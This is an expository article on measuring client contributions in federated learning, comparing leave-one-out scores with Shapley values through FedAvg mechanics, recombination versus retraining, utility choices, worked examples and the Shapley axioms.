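# Scoring Clients in Federated Learning by Leave-One-Out and Shapley Values

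## Federated learning and why clients are scored

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the parties who hold them. Each party, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the result to a central server, which combines the results into one shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They intended it for phones, whose typed messages and photographs make good training data but are often too private or too large to upload. Daly, Eichner and colleagues report in *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) that Google, Apple and Meta now run such systems in production. Others have proposed or built versions for hospitals, banks and drug companies, which can't pool their records because of the law or commercial rivalry.

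In federated learning, the server's operator never sees the clients' data, and so cannot directly check whether a client's labels are right, whether its data add anything new, or whether it did any training at all. Contribution scores are an attempt to assess this indirectly, by estimating how good the shared model would have been without a given client.

### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. Federated averaging (FedAvg), which McMahan and colleagues proposed, is still one of the most popular methods in practice. In each round, the server picks the clients that will take part and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters. Each client improves its copy by stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch of its own examples, works out which way to move the parameters to reduce the loss (a measure of prediction error), and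 takes a small step that way. It repeats this, often for several passes over its data, and then sends back its new parameters or, equivalently, the change in them, which is called its update. The server averages the clients' new parameters to get the starting model for the next round.

The average gives more weight to clients with more data. If client $k$ has $n_k$ examples, the participating clients have $n$ examples between them, and $w_{t+1}^k$ is the model that client $k$ returns in round $t$, then the new shared model is

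$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k, \qquad \Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t .$$

In a simple example, clients A, B and C have 100, 300 and 600 examples, and the model has a single parameter, currently 2.0. After local training, A returns 3.0, B returns 2.4 and C returns 1.8, so their updates are +1.0, +0.4 and −0.2. Weighted by each client's share of the data (0.1, 0.3 and 0.6), the updates sum to 0.10 + 0.12 − 0.12 = 0.10, and the parameter becomes 2.1. A's update is the largest, but it contributes only 0.10 because A has a tenth of the data.

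Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks can produce a bad model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks on separate sets of 600 handwritten digits and then averaged them. The average was a bad model when the two networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. This is why the server begins every round by sending all clients the same model. The result also matters for scoring, because many methods construct "the model without client C" by averaging the other clients' updates. Doing more training on the clients reduces communication. FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than a method in which clients compute one gradient and report back.

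The formula weights each client only by its number of examples. If C's 600 labels were random, C would still get 60% of the weight. Kuznetsov and Wang (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value*, criticize fixed weights in general because they do not reflect what clients actually contribute, which can change from round to round, and because they let poor or malicious clients skew the model.

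### Who the clients are and how their data differ

Federated learning covers two quite different settings. In cross-silo learning, the clients are organisations, typically between 2 and 100 of them, and nearly all are available in every round. In cross-device learning, they are phones or other devices. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, estimate that there can be up to ten billion devices, that the server samples perhaps 50 to 5,000 of them per round, and that 5% or more of those sampled drop out because of flat batteries or lost connections. Training in which only some clients take part in each round is called partial participation.

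Scoring suits federated learning among a few organisations much better than cross-device learning on phones. A score must belong to an identifiable client, but in typical cross-device systems the server keeps no client identifiers, and a given phone will probably take part in training at most once. One phone among thousands also barely changes the result. Most scoring experiments therefore simulate a handful of organisations.

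MELLODDY, a European project that ran from 2019 to 2022, is a real example of cross-silo federated learning. Ten competing pharmaceutical companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer and Novartis, trained a joint model to predict how small molecules behave in laboratory tests. They treated their measurements as trade secrets. The project's results paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), reports that the companies' data totalled more than 2.6 billion measurements on over 21 million molecules. According to *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022), the companies combined their gradients after every training step, whereas strict FedAvg would have let each company train for a while before averaging the models. They shared only the lower part of the network, and each company kept the part that made predictions for its own tests.

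Clients' data usually differ in kind as well as in amount. Data are IID ("independent and identically distributed") across clients when each client's data look like a random draw from everyone's data combined. In the notation of McMahan and colleagues, this means $\mathbb{E}[F_k(w)] = f(w)$, where $F_k(w)$ is the average loss of model $w$ on client $k$'s data and $f(w)$ is its average loss on all the data. Otherwise the data are non-IID, and a client's own loss can be a very poor approximation of the overall loss. *Evaluating client contribution in Federated learning*, a post by the FAU DCN research group at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, gives the example of hospitals in different areas, which treat different populations.

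Avent and colleagues distinguish several ways this happens. The mix of labels can vary (few people outside Australia photograph kangaroos), or the same label can look different from place to place, as parked cars do under snow. People may also label the same thing differently, particularly when the label records a sentiment or a preference. Most experiments vary only the mix of labels, because this is easy to do with an existing dataset. They usually draw each client's mix from a Dirichlet distribution with one parameter. The smaller the parameter, the more the clients differ, and at small values each client has only a few kinds of example. Kuznetsov and Wang use 0.1 for their non-IID clients, which is a severe setting. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) uses a milder 0.5 for most of its tests.

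Scoring is hard mainly because clients' data are non-IID. If only one hospital treats a rare disease, its update will be unlike any other client's, which makes it hard to tell apart from a saboteur's.

### The clients that scores are meant to catch

Five kinds of bad client recur in the literature. A client with noisy labels has many wrong labels in its data, perhaps through carelessness, and its update carries those errors into the model. A label-flipping client changes its labels on purpose, for instance by marking every cat as a dog. A sign-flipping client trains honestly but reverses the sign of its update, so the server moves the model in the wrong direction. A backdoor client trains the model to behave normally except on inputs with a hidden trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, for which the model gives the answer the attacker wants. A free-rider does no useful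 training but still receives the finished model. It may send random numbers because an empty update is easy to spot.

*On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025) sorts deliberate attacks by where the tampering occurs. Data poisoning, such as label flipping, alters the client's local dataset, while model poisoning, such as sign flipping, alters the update before the client sends it. Either method can introduce a backdoor.

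Researchers simulate these clients in fairly stylised ways. To test noisy labels, Jaramillo Velez and colleagues randomise a steadily larger share of the labels across nine clients, from none at the first to all at the ninth. The FAU DCN post describes a toy case on handwritten digits in which five of nine clients agree to scramble the labels in the same way. Plain FedAvg could not consistently get above 50% accuracy there, which is unsurprising when most clients have scrambled labels. Real errors are unlikely to be so regular, and detecting a client with entirely random labels is an easy test for a score.

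### Coalitions, utility and marginal contributions

The vocabulary for scoring comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of how groups might share what they produce together. A coalition is any subset of the clients, including none or all of them. Clients A, B and C form eight coalitions. In general, $n$ clients form $2^n$ coalitions, so MELLODDY's ten companies form 1,024 and twenty clients form more than a million.

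A utility function $v$ assigns each coalition a number, almost always the accuracy of that coalition's model, or its fall in loss, on a validation set of labelled examples kept out of training. Game theorists set the utility of the empty coalition to zero. An untrained model that guesses among ten classes is right about 10% of the time, so a utility that follows this convention has to measure improvement over the starting model.

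The marginal contribution of a client to a coalition is the change in utility when the client joins:

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S).$$

Suppose a model trained on the data of clients A and B classifies 80% of the validation set correctly, and one trained on the data of A, B and C classifies 86% correctly. Then C's marginal contribution to the coalition of A and B is 6 percentage points. If A alone reaches 60% and A with C reaches 78%, C's marginal contribution to A is 18 points. C's data are the same in both cases, but its contribution depends on what data the other clients already have. Of the two main scores, leave-one-out measures only what a client adds to all the others together, while the Shapley value averages the client's marginal contributions over every order in which the clients could join.

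The scores then depend on the validation set, which somebody has to supply. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues assume a set that represents the whole population, with equal numbers of examples from each class, and suggest that clients could generate artificial examples if nobody can share real ones. A client whose speciality is missing from the set will look useless however good its data are. It is hard to see what a common validation set for MELLODDY would have contained, because the companies' prediction tasks were private and few of them matched. Firms that study the same protein still run their own tests on it.

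### Three uses for a score

Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State (2026) observe in *FedRandom* that companies that join a federation bear costs and may expect compensation, and that the contribution estimates used to set it can also help identify malicious clients and free-riders. A score can also replace the weight $n_k/n$ in the averaging formula, so that the server gives more weight to clients whose updates help.

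Some of these needs were more pressing than others in MELLODDY. Oldenhof and colleagues saw little danger of sabotage, because the partners had audited the code and a company that poisoned the model would also get a worse model itself. That argument holds as long as a company wants only the model. Pejo and colleagues point out that when clients are paid according to their scores, a client has a reason to tamper with its updates just enough to raise its own score or lower a rival's, while leaving the model largely intact.

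The project used the default weighting, which counts every data point equally and so gave companies with more data more influence. It also considered schemes that would have evened out the companies' influence, but the default turned out better for the joint model.

All ten companies gained from the joint model. It typically closed 4% of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect one at classifying molecules as active or inactive, and 2% at predicting how active they were. But the gains did not match the contributions, according to Andrew Buchanan, a former principal scientist at AstraZeneca. "If you put a lot of data in, you didn't get much out," he told Amsen (2026) in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*. This is one person's account, but Avent and colleagues had already described the general worry that competitors may hold back if a rival who contributes less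 receives the same model. They suggest payments, or models whose quality matches each client's contribution, and both require a score. Oldenhof and colleagues likewise call scoring critical if partners want to sell a joint model and split the proceeds. Scoring was difficult in their case because encryption hid each company's gradients from the server, and most scoring methods use those gradients.

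The three purposes place different requirements on a score. Ranking a bad client last may be enough to identify it, but payments depend on the sizes of the scores, so a method can rank clients very well and still be unsuitable for setting their payments. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues illustrate this with three clients. Scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.97 rank the clients in the same order as scores of 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35, but if $10,000 is divided in proportion to the scores, the lowest client receives $100 in the first case and $3,200 in the second.

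Using accuracy as the utility function causes a further problem. A successful backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary examples intact, so the score does not penalise the client for planting it. More generally, the clients who make a model accurate need not be the ones who make it trustworthy. Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, tested this on census records, small images and film reviews. He scored the same clients separately by their effect on the model's accuracy, its tolerance of random noise, its resistance to inputs designed to fool it and, except for the film reviews, its equal treatment of groups. He then compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

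With 20 clients, every correlation between the accuracy ranking and another ranking was within 0.08 of zero, and Pejo concludes that the qualities are largely independent. With four clients, however, 11 of the 16 correlations exceeded 0.1 in absolute value, ranging from −0.39 on images, where the clients who helped accuracy tended to hurt robustness, to 0.31 on film reviews. Some of the near-zero figures come from runs with IID data, where clients are almost interchangeable and any ranking of them is mostly noise. The non-IID runs are better evidence, and in them the accuracy ranking was at best a weak guide to the others.

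## What it means to remove a client

Leave-one-out and the Shapley value both compare models trained with and without a given client, but ordinary training produces only one model. The clients can train the other models from scratch, or the server can build them from updates it has already received. These two ways of getting the models can give the same client very different scores.

### Retraining and recombination

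Retraining is the most literal way to remove a client. The members of a coalition train a new model from the original starting parameters, as if the other clients did not exist. An early method described in *Recent Advances on Federated Learning* (2023) does this for one client at a time: it deletes the client's data, retrains, and scores the client by the difference between the old model and the new one. If $w_0$ is the starting model, $D_S$ the coalition's data, $\mathcal{A}$ the training procedure and $V$ a model's performance on the validation set, the coalition's utility is

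$$v(S) = V\big(\mathcal{A}(w_0, D_S)\big).$$

The drawback is that the clients must do this extra training for each coalition. In *Profit Allocation for Federated Learning*, Song, Tong and Wei (2019) proposed recombination instead. The server keeps the updates that clients send during ordinary training. To build a coalition's model, it averages the updates of that coalition's members and applies the result, without any new training. In *GTG-Shapley*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out that the server can then do all the scoring itself, with no extra computation by the clients.

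Song and colleagues proposed two versions. The multi-round version starts from the current shared model $w_t$ in every round. If $n_S$ is the number of examples that the coalition's members have between them, the coalition's model is

$$w_{t+1}^S = w_t + \sum_{k \in S} \frac{n_k}{n_S}\,\Delta_k .$$

The server scores the clients in each round and adds up the scores at the end. The one-round version gives each coalition a running model of its own, which starts at $w_0$ and never returns to the shared model:

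$$\tilde{w}_{t+1}^S = \tilde{w}_t^S + \sum_{k \in S} \frac{n_k}{n_S}\,\Delta_k .$$

"One-round" means the server calculates scores only once, when training is over. The name is confusing because training itself can last for many rounds.

Both versions reuse updates that the other clients computed while client C was taking part, so recombination doesn't account for how C's absence would have changed later updates. Without C, the shared model would have been different after the first round, so the other clients would have started the second round from a different model and sent different updates.

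A one-parameter model shows how much this can matter. The best value is 8 for client A's and client B's data, and −4 for client C's. All three have the same number of examples. The parameter starts at 0, and in each round every client moves its copy halfway to its own best value. In round 1, the updates are 4, 4 and −2, so the shared parameter becomes 2. In round 2, A and B each send 3 and C sends −3, which moves it to 3. The best value for the validation set is also 8, and the loss is the distance from 8. The table gives the parameter to the nearest whole number.

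| Model | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 10 | C's leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model, with C | 2 | 3 | 4 | |
| Without C, by retraining | 4 | 6 | 8 | −4 |
| Without C, by one-round recombination | 4 | 7 | 24 | +12 |
| Without C, by multi-round recombination | 4 | 5 | 6 | −20 (−2 in each round) |

If A and B retrain without C, they reach 8, so C's presence raises the model's loss by 4 units. In the real run, C keeps pulling the shared parameter down, and A and B keep sending positive updates to offset this. One-round recombination adds up these corrections but leaves out the C updates they were correcting. The parameter overshoots to 24, and C appears very valuable although it did only harm. Multi-round recombination avoids this because it restarts from the shared model every round. But the parameter never gets past 6, and C loses 2 points for the same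 disagreement in each of the ten rounds.

The example is extreme because C's data pull in the opposite direction from everyone else's. If all the clients had the same best value, all three methods would give C a score of zero. Still, the build-up of error is a known problem, and Chen, Li and colleagues left the one-round version out of their experiments in *Contributions Estimation in Federated Learning* (2024) because of it. The one-round version is still used for its efficiency, for example in the federated learning system that *SCOPE-FL* (2026) describes.

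### How close recombination comes to retraining

Fan, Fang and colleagues (2021) note in *Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning* that recombination is exact if training lasts for a single round and every client takes part. ("Horizontal" means that the clients hold the same kind of information about different people or things.) With more rounds, the size of the error has to be measured.

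Liu and colleagues tested this with ten clients and images of handwritten digits. They calculated Shapley values by retraining every coalition and compared them with values from several faster methods, including their own refinement of the multi-round version. The refinement's error stayed below 0.01 when the clients had the same mix of digits, even if they had different amounts of data, wrong labels or images with added noise. It exceeded 0.01 only when each client had mostly two digits. In that setting, a method that retrains just a sample of the coalitions came closer to the true values than the plain multi-round version. As in the one-parameter example, recombination worked best when the clients' data were alike.

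Chen and colleagues report results less favourable to recombination. They split tables of census records, bank customers and game results among eight clients, and ranked the clients by each score. They then removed the top-ranked clients one by one and measured how fast accuracy fell. When clients differed in how much data they had, accuracy fell more slowly with recombined Shapley values than with retrained ones, so recombination was worse at finding the most valuable clients. When clients differed in their mix of labels, the recombined scores did moderately well. The digit experiment would suggest a different pattern. Perhaps clients with similar data send similar updates however much data they have, which would make it hard to tell them apart by recombination.

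The test also favors retraining, because it measures each ranking by the accuracy of models trained on the remaining clients' data. Even so, the two studies suggest that recombination can come close to retraining, but not reliably.

Wang, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning*, argue that the retrained Shapley value is the wrong quantity to estimate. It assumes that a coalition's utility does not depend on the order in which its members' data enter training. This assumption is reasonable when one organisation holds all the data and shuffles them, but federated clients can take part at different times, and later updates may matter less because training usually takes smaller steps towards the end. Wang and colleagues therefore treat everything before a given round as fixed, and value each coalition by what its updates add in that round.

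This argument is convincing for some purposes. If companies are dividing the proceeds from a model they have already trained, it makes sense to score what each company did in that run. If they are deciding whether to keep a member next year, they need to know how good the model would be without that member, which they can measure directly only by retraining.

### Dropping an update or subtracting it

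Even within one round, there are two ways to remove C. The server can drop C's update and average the others again, as Liu and colleagues do. Fan and colleagues also average again, but weight every client equally regardless of how much data it has. The other way is to subtract C's share of the update from the shared model, which is how Jaramillo Velez and colleagues define leave-one-out.

Re-averaging without a client and subtracting its share of the average give different models. In the first round of the example, the updates 4, 4 and −2 average to 2. Re-averaging without C gives (4 + 4)/2 = 4. C's share of the average is −2/3, so subtracting it gives 2 + 2/3, or about 2.67. Subtraction still divides by three, as if C had sent an update of zero.

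In general, let $p_i$ be client $i$'s weight in the average and $\bar{\Delta}$ the average update of all the clients. Removing client $i$ changes the average update by

$$\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\,(\bar{\Delta} - \Delta_i) \quad \text{with re-averaging, and by} \quad -p_i\,\Delta_i \quad \text{with subtraction.}$$

Re-averaging thus compares a client with the average client, while subtraction compares it with a client that sends nothing. Suppose A and B send 4, a free-rider sends 0, and a larger step would improve the model. Subtraction gives the free-rider a leave-one-out score of exactly zero, but re-averaging gives it a negative score because its empty update shrinks the average from 4 to 2.67.

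The choice between re-averaging and subtraction also affects the scores of clients with identical data. If three clients all send 4, re-averaging without any one of them still gives 4, so each has a leave-one-out score of zero. Subtraction gives 2.67, so each gets a positive score if the full step was an improvement. In that case, a consortium that paid its members by leave-one-out score would pay these three only if it used subtraction.

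A client's scores under subtraction and re-averaging can differ greatly in relative terms, or even in sign, even when there are many clients. With 100 equal clients, re-averaging gives an update only about 1% larger than subtraction does, but the effect of removing one client is similarly small.

Re-averaging is closer to the literal meaning of removal. If C had never joined, FedAvg would have averaged only the updates from A and B, without leaving a gap for C's.

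### Accuracy or loss

The utility function turns the performance of each coalition's model into a number. For classification, Chen and colleagues recommend accuracy, or the macro F1 score if some classes are much rarer than others. A class's F1 score combines the share of its examples that the model labels correctly with the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct. The macro F1 score is the unweighted average of these scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. For predicting quantities, they suggest $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than always guessing the average.

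Fan and colleagues instead use the fall in loss during a round:

$$v_t(S) = \ell(w_t) - \ell(w_{t+1}^S),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on the validation set. The empty coalition leaves the model unchanged, so its utility is zero, as game theorists require.

Accuracy and loss can give the same client different scores. Suppose a client's update raises the model's probability for the correct label of one image from 0.55 to 0.95. The model was already right, so accuracy does not change, but the usual classification loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, falls from 0.60 to 0.05. Accuracy is also coarse. On 500 validation examples it changes in steps of 0.2 percentage points, and removing one of twenty clients may change only a few predictions.

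Loss picks up smaller changes, but a few very confident mistakes can dominate it. An example whose correct label gets a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the total loss, about as much as ten examples whose correct labels get a probability of 0.5.

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics*, conclude that the choice of utility should depend on the task. A consortium of hospitals that wants a better model can use accuracy or loss. If it wants to know which hospital's data led the model to a particular diagnosis, it should use the model's output for that patient.

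### Who holds the validation set, and what is in it

Fan et al. and Chen et al. both assume that the server holds the validation set. This is slightly odd, since the point of federated learning is that the server does not have the clients' data. A client could supply the set, but then clients with data similar to that client's would tend to score well.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a good validation set can be hard to get, so they tried doing without one. They replaced accuracy with the number of examples, the diversity of the data, or the similarity between a coalition's updates and those of all the clients together. Similarity was a good substitute when every client was honest. When two clients flipped the labels on 80% of their data, none of the measures could fully replace accuracy.

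A validation set can also undervalue a client if it contains only a few examples of the client's speciality. Suppose it has 1,000 scans, ten of which show a rare disease. One hospital's data increase the number of those ten that the model recognises from none to nine, which raises overall accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. Another hospital's data improve accuracy on the other 990 scans by two points, which raises overall accuracy by almost two points, so the second hospital gets more than twice the credit.

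If the utility function averages the accuracy on the two groups of scans instead, the first hospital adds 45 points and the second adds one. The right weighting depends on what the model is for. Equal weighting also makes the first hospital's score sensitive to single answers, because there are only ten scans of the disease and one more or one fewer correct answer changes the score by five points. The better remedy is to collect more of those scans, if anyone can share them.

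Leave-one-out and the Shapley value are both additive, meaning that if the utility function is a sum of parts, a client's score is the sum of its scores on those parts. A consortium can therefore score its members separately on each group of patients and decide how to weight the groups afterwards.

### Scores for qualities other than accuracy

Besides accuracy, Pejo scored clients on reliability, resilience and fairness, using measures meant to be separate from the model's accuracy. Reliability is the share of predictions that stay the same when he adds random noise to the input. Resilience is the share of correctly classified examples that the model still classifies correctly after an attack designed to change its answer. Fairness is one minus the gap between two groups in how often the model predicts a given outcome.

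The groups in the census records were men and women. The images had no such groups, so Pejo created one by turning 5% of the images in each class grey. This makes the fairness results for images hard to interpret.

He trained each model for ten rounds and repeated every experiment five times. He excluded the first round from the scores because the jump from an untrained model would have outweighed the changes in all later rounds.

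Pejo bases his conclusion that the qualities are largely independent mainly on an approximate Shapley value. His leave-one-out results fit it less well. With 20 clients, 9 of the 16 correlations exceeded 0.1 in absolute value. On non-IID images, the accuracy ranking correlated at −0.37 with the reliability ranking and at −0.55 with the resilience ranking, so the clients that helped accuracy tended to make the model easier to disrupt.

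The way the image model changed during training may explain this. Its reliability and resilience were both around 0.9 after the first round, then fell to between about 0.05 and 0.3 as accuracy rose. A client who helped training progress would therefore have lowered both.

Reliability and resilience were also correlated with each other, consistently above 0.5 in the non-IID tests with four clients, so "largely independent" is too strong in general. Still, if a consortium cares about robustness, paying its members for accuracy alone could reward those who weaken the model. Pejo did not test whether replacing accuracy with loss would also reorder the clients, and leaves that to future work.

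## Leave-one-out and the Shapley value on one example

Suppose five clients train a model together. A and B hold the same data, and C holds different data. D and E are attackers who mislabel their examples in the same way. A coalition's utility is the number of percentage points by which its model beats the starting model on the validation set. It gains 10 points if A or B is present and 6 if C is present, and it loses 4 if D or E is present:

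$$v(S) = 10\,[\text{A or B in } S] + 6\,[\text{C in } S] - 4\,[\text{D or E in } S],$$

where each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A and C together reach 16 points, and all five clients reach 12. A second copy of the same data adds nothing, and a second attacker does no further damage.

Real clients often have overlapping data, though they are rarely exact copies of each other. *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026), a paper on scoring federated clients from their updates, describes the same effect in training. If a coalition's updates have already reduced the loss in some direction, another client with a similar update has a marginal contribution of about zero.

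### Leave-one-out scores

If $N$ is the set of all clients, client $i$'s leave-one-out score is

$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

If A leaves, B still supplies the 10 points, so the utility stays at 12 and A scores zero. B scores zero for the same reason. If C leaves, the utility falls from 12 to 6, so C scores 6. If D leaves, E still lowers the utility by the full amount, so D scores zero, and so does E.

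A and B supply most of the model's accuracy, and D and E are the only clients who harm it, yet all four score zero. If the server dropped every client with a score of zero, it would keep only C and be left with 6 points, half of what it started with. If it kept all the clients, it would still lose 4 points to the attack.

Each zero is still correct for a decision about that client alone. If a consortium is deciding whether to renew A's membership and everyone else is staying, A is worth nothing to it. The scores become misleading when the consortium reads them together, because it can do without either A or B but not both.

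Rescoring the clients after each removal would help. If the server removes D, E's score drops to −4, and if it removes A, B's score rises to 10. But the server can't tell from the original scores that it should remove D rather than A. With three such attackers, it would have to remove two of them before the third one's score changed.

Conversely, leave-one-out gives too much total credit to clients who matter only in combination. Suppose the model gained the 10 points only when A and B were both present. Removing either would then lose all 10 points, so each would score 10, and their scores would add up to 20 for a gain of 10.

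### The Shapley value as an average over joining orders

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in the early 1950s. If the clients joined one at a time, each would get credit for the change in utility when it joined. A client's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible joining order.

The table shows one order, the same order in reverse, and the average over all 120 orders of five clients.

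| Joining order | A | B | C | D | E | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, A, C, B, E | 10 | 0 | 6 | −4 | 0 | 12 |
| E, B, C, A, D | 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 | −4 | 12 |
| Average over all orders (Shapley value) | 5 | 5 | 6 | −2 | −2 | 12 |
| Leave-one-out, for comparison | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

A adds 10 points in the half of the orders where it joins before B and nothing in the others, so its average is 5. Likewise, the attack's 4-point loss counts against D only when D joins before E, so D's average is −2. C adds 6 points in every order, so its average is 6.

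The Shapley value thus separates the useful duplicates from the attackers, which leave-one-out could not do. In symbols, let $\pi$ be an order and $P_i^\pi$ the set of clients who join before $i$ in that order. With $n$ clients, the Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^\pi)\big].$$

Each client's share of the credit shrinks as more clients split it. If ten identical attackers replaced D and E, the damage would still be 4 points, but each attacker would score only −0.4. A server checking for large negative scores could easily miss them.

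### The Shapley value as a sum over coalitions

Many orders give client $i$ the same marginal contribution, because only the set of clients already present matters and not the order in which they came. If the members of $S$ join before $i$, they can do so in $|S|!$ orders, where $|S|$ is the number of members. The remaining clients can follow in $(n-|S|-1)!$ orders. Dividing by the total number of orders gives the weight of each coalition in the second form of the formula:

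$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Lin and colleagues give both forms and note that the joining-order form suits methods that estimate the value from a random sample of orders.

We can compute A's value by hand from the coalition form, starting with the 16 coalitions that A can join. Eight of them already include B, so A adds nothing. A adds 10 points to each of the other eight, which contain no clients besides C, D and E.

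| Clients already present | Number of coalitions | Weight of each | Contribution to A's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0! × 4! / 5! = 1/5 | 10 × 1/5 = 2 |
| One of C, D and E | 3 | 1! × 3! / 5! = 1/20 | 10 × 3/20 = 1.5 |
| Two of C, D and E | 3 | 2! × 2! / 5! = 1/30 | 10 × 3/30 = 1 |
| C, D and E | 1 | 3! × 1! / 5! = 1/20 | 10 × 1/20 = 0.5 |

The contributions add up to 5, as before.

Equation 1 in Jaramillo Velez and colleagues has a misprint in the weight. The correct weight also equals $1/\big(n\binom{n-1}{|S|}\big)$, where the binomial coefficient $\binom{n-1}{|S|}$ is the number of coalitions of size $|S|$ that client $i$ could join. The paper multiplies by this coefficient instead of dividing by it. In the five-client example, the printed formula would give A a score of 70, although all the clients together achieve only 12.

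### Four axioms and one solution

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. These axioms assume that the empty coalition has a utility of zero.

- Efficiency: the clients' scores add up to $v(N)$, the utility of all the clients together.
- Symmetry: two clients who make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them get the same score.
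- Null player: a client who never changes any coalition's utility scores zero.
- Additivity: if a utility function is the sum of two others, each client's score is the sum of its scores under those two.

The standard proof, which the lecture notes *The Shapley value* follow, breaks a game into very simple pieces called unanimity games. In the unanimity game $u_T$, a coalition has a utility of 1 if it contains every member of the group $T$, and 0 otherwise. The five-client example breaks down as follows:

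$$v = 10u_{A} + 10u_{B} - 10u_{AB} + 6u_{C} - 4u_{D} - 4u_{E} + 4u_{DE}.$$

The term $-10u_{AB}$ corrects for counting the shared data twice, and $+4u_{DE}$ does the same for the attack.

The axioms determine the scores in each piece. In $-10u_{AB}$, C, D and E have no effect, so they score zero. A and B are interchangeable, so they get equal scores. By efficiency, those scores add up to −10, so each is −5. By additivity, A's score in the whole game is 10 − 5 = 5. The same steps give D a score of −4 + 2 = −2. Every game breaks down into unanimity games in exactly one way, so the axioms determine the scores uniquely in every game.

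The proof needs all four axioms. Dropping any one of them allows other rules, some of which give strange results in the example.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | Efficiency |
| Marginal contributions in the fixed order D, A, C, B, E | 10 | 0 | 6 | −4 | 0 | Symmetry |
| Equal shares of the total | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | Null player |
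| Leave-one-out, rescaled to add up to the total | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | Additivity |

### Which axioms matter for detection

Efficiency matters little for finding bad clients. Wang and Jia (2022) point out in *Data Banzhaf* that tripling every score would break the axiom but leave the ranking unchanged. They add that utility in machine learning is often not directly connected to money, so the scores may not need to sum to the total utility. Kwon and Zou (2022) also drop efficiency in *Beta Shapley*, as "not critical for machine learning settings".

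The axioms can't explain why the Shapley value exposes D and E, because leave-one-out also satisfies symmetry, the null-player axiom and additivity, and efficiency doesn't affect the ranking. The Shapley value finds the attackers because it includes coalitions that lack one of them. For detection, the important choice is therefore which coalitions to count and how much weight to give each.

The null-player axiom is still useful because it gives the scores a natural zero point. A client that has no effect on any coalition scores zero, though a client that scores zero may also help some coalitions and harm others. Symmetry is also a sensible minimum requirement, because a client's score should not depend on its position in a list.

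### Which axioms matter for payment

Efficiency matters much more when there is a fixed sum to divide. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues argue that this is the usual situation in federated learning, where scores belong to organisations and determine their rewards, quotas or priorities. The leave-one-out scores in the example add up to only 6 of the 12 points, so half of the money would be left over.

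Rescaling the scores solves this, but it gives everything to C, so efficiency alone does not make a division fair. An efficient division can also be impractical. The Shapley values of A, B and C add up to 16, and the total for all clients is 12 only because D and E have negative values. To pay A, B and C in full, the consortium would have to collect the other 4 from the attackers, D and E.

Symmetry is harder to reject, but some clients may dispute its results. A and B get 5 points each and C gets 6, although either A or B alone would have brought in 10. If A had been in the consortium for years before B offered the same data, A might reasonably object to losing half its share. The Shapley value ignores who came first because it averages over all joining orders.

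There is less agreement about additivity. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues are willing to give it up to keep efficiency. They describe it as mainly a technical condition rather than a requirement of fairness, which seems right. But they also say that it assumes clients' contributions are additive and independent, which rarely holds in federated learning. This confuses adding clients' contributions with adding utility functions. The axiom concerns only the second, and it allows any amount of overlap between clients. A and B overlap completely, and the Shapley value still satisfies the axiom.

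If the clients' contributions were independent, each client would add the same amount to every coalition. Its leave-one-out score would then equal its Shapley value, and there would be no need for the Shapley value. *Rewarding the Heroes* similarly points out that a utility function with this property would make the Shapley analysis redundant.

Additivity also lets a consortium score its members separately on each group of patients or, as Wang and colleagues note, for each application that uses their data. The consortium can also add up scores from successive rounds, as in *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value*. The drawback is that when a score is a fixed weighted sum of coalitions' utilities, a client can work out which of those utilities to raise or lower to increase its own score, as Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) show in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful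 Data Valuation*.

### Semivalues and the Banzhaf value

If the scores don't have to add up to the total, there are many ways to average a client's marginal contributions. A semivalue is any score of the form

$$\psi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} w_{|S|}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

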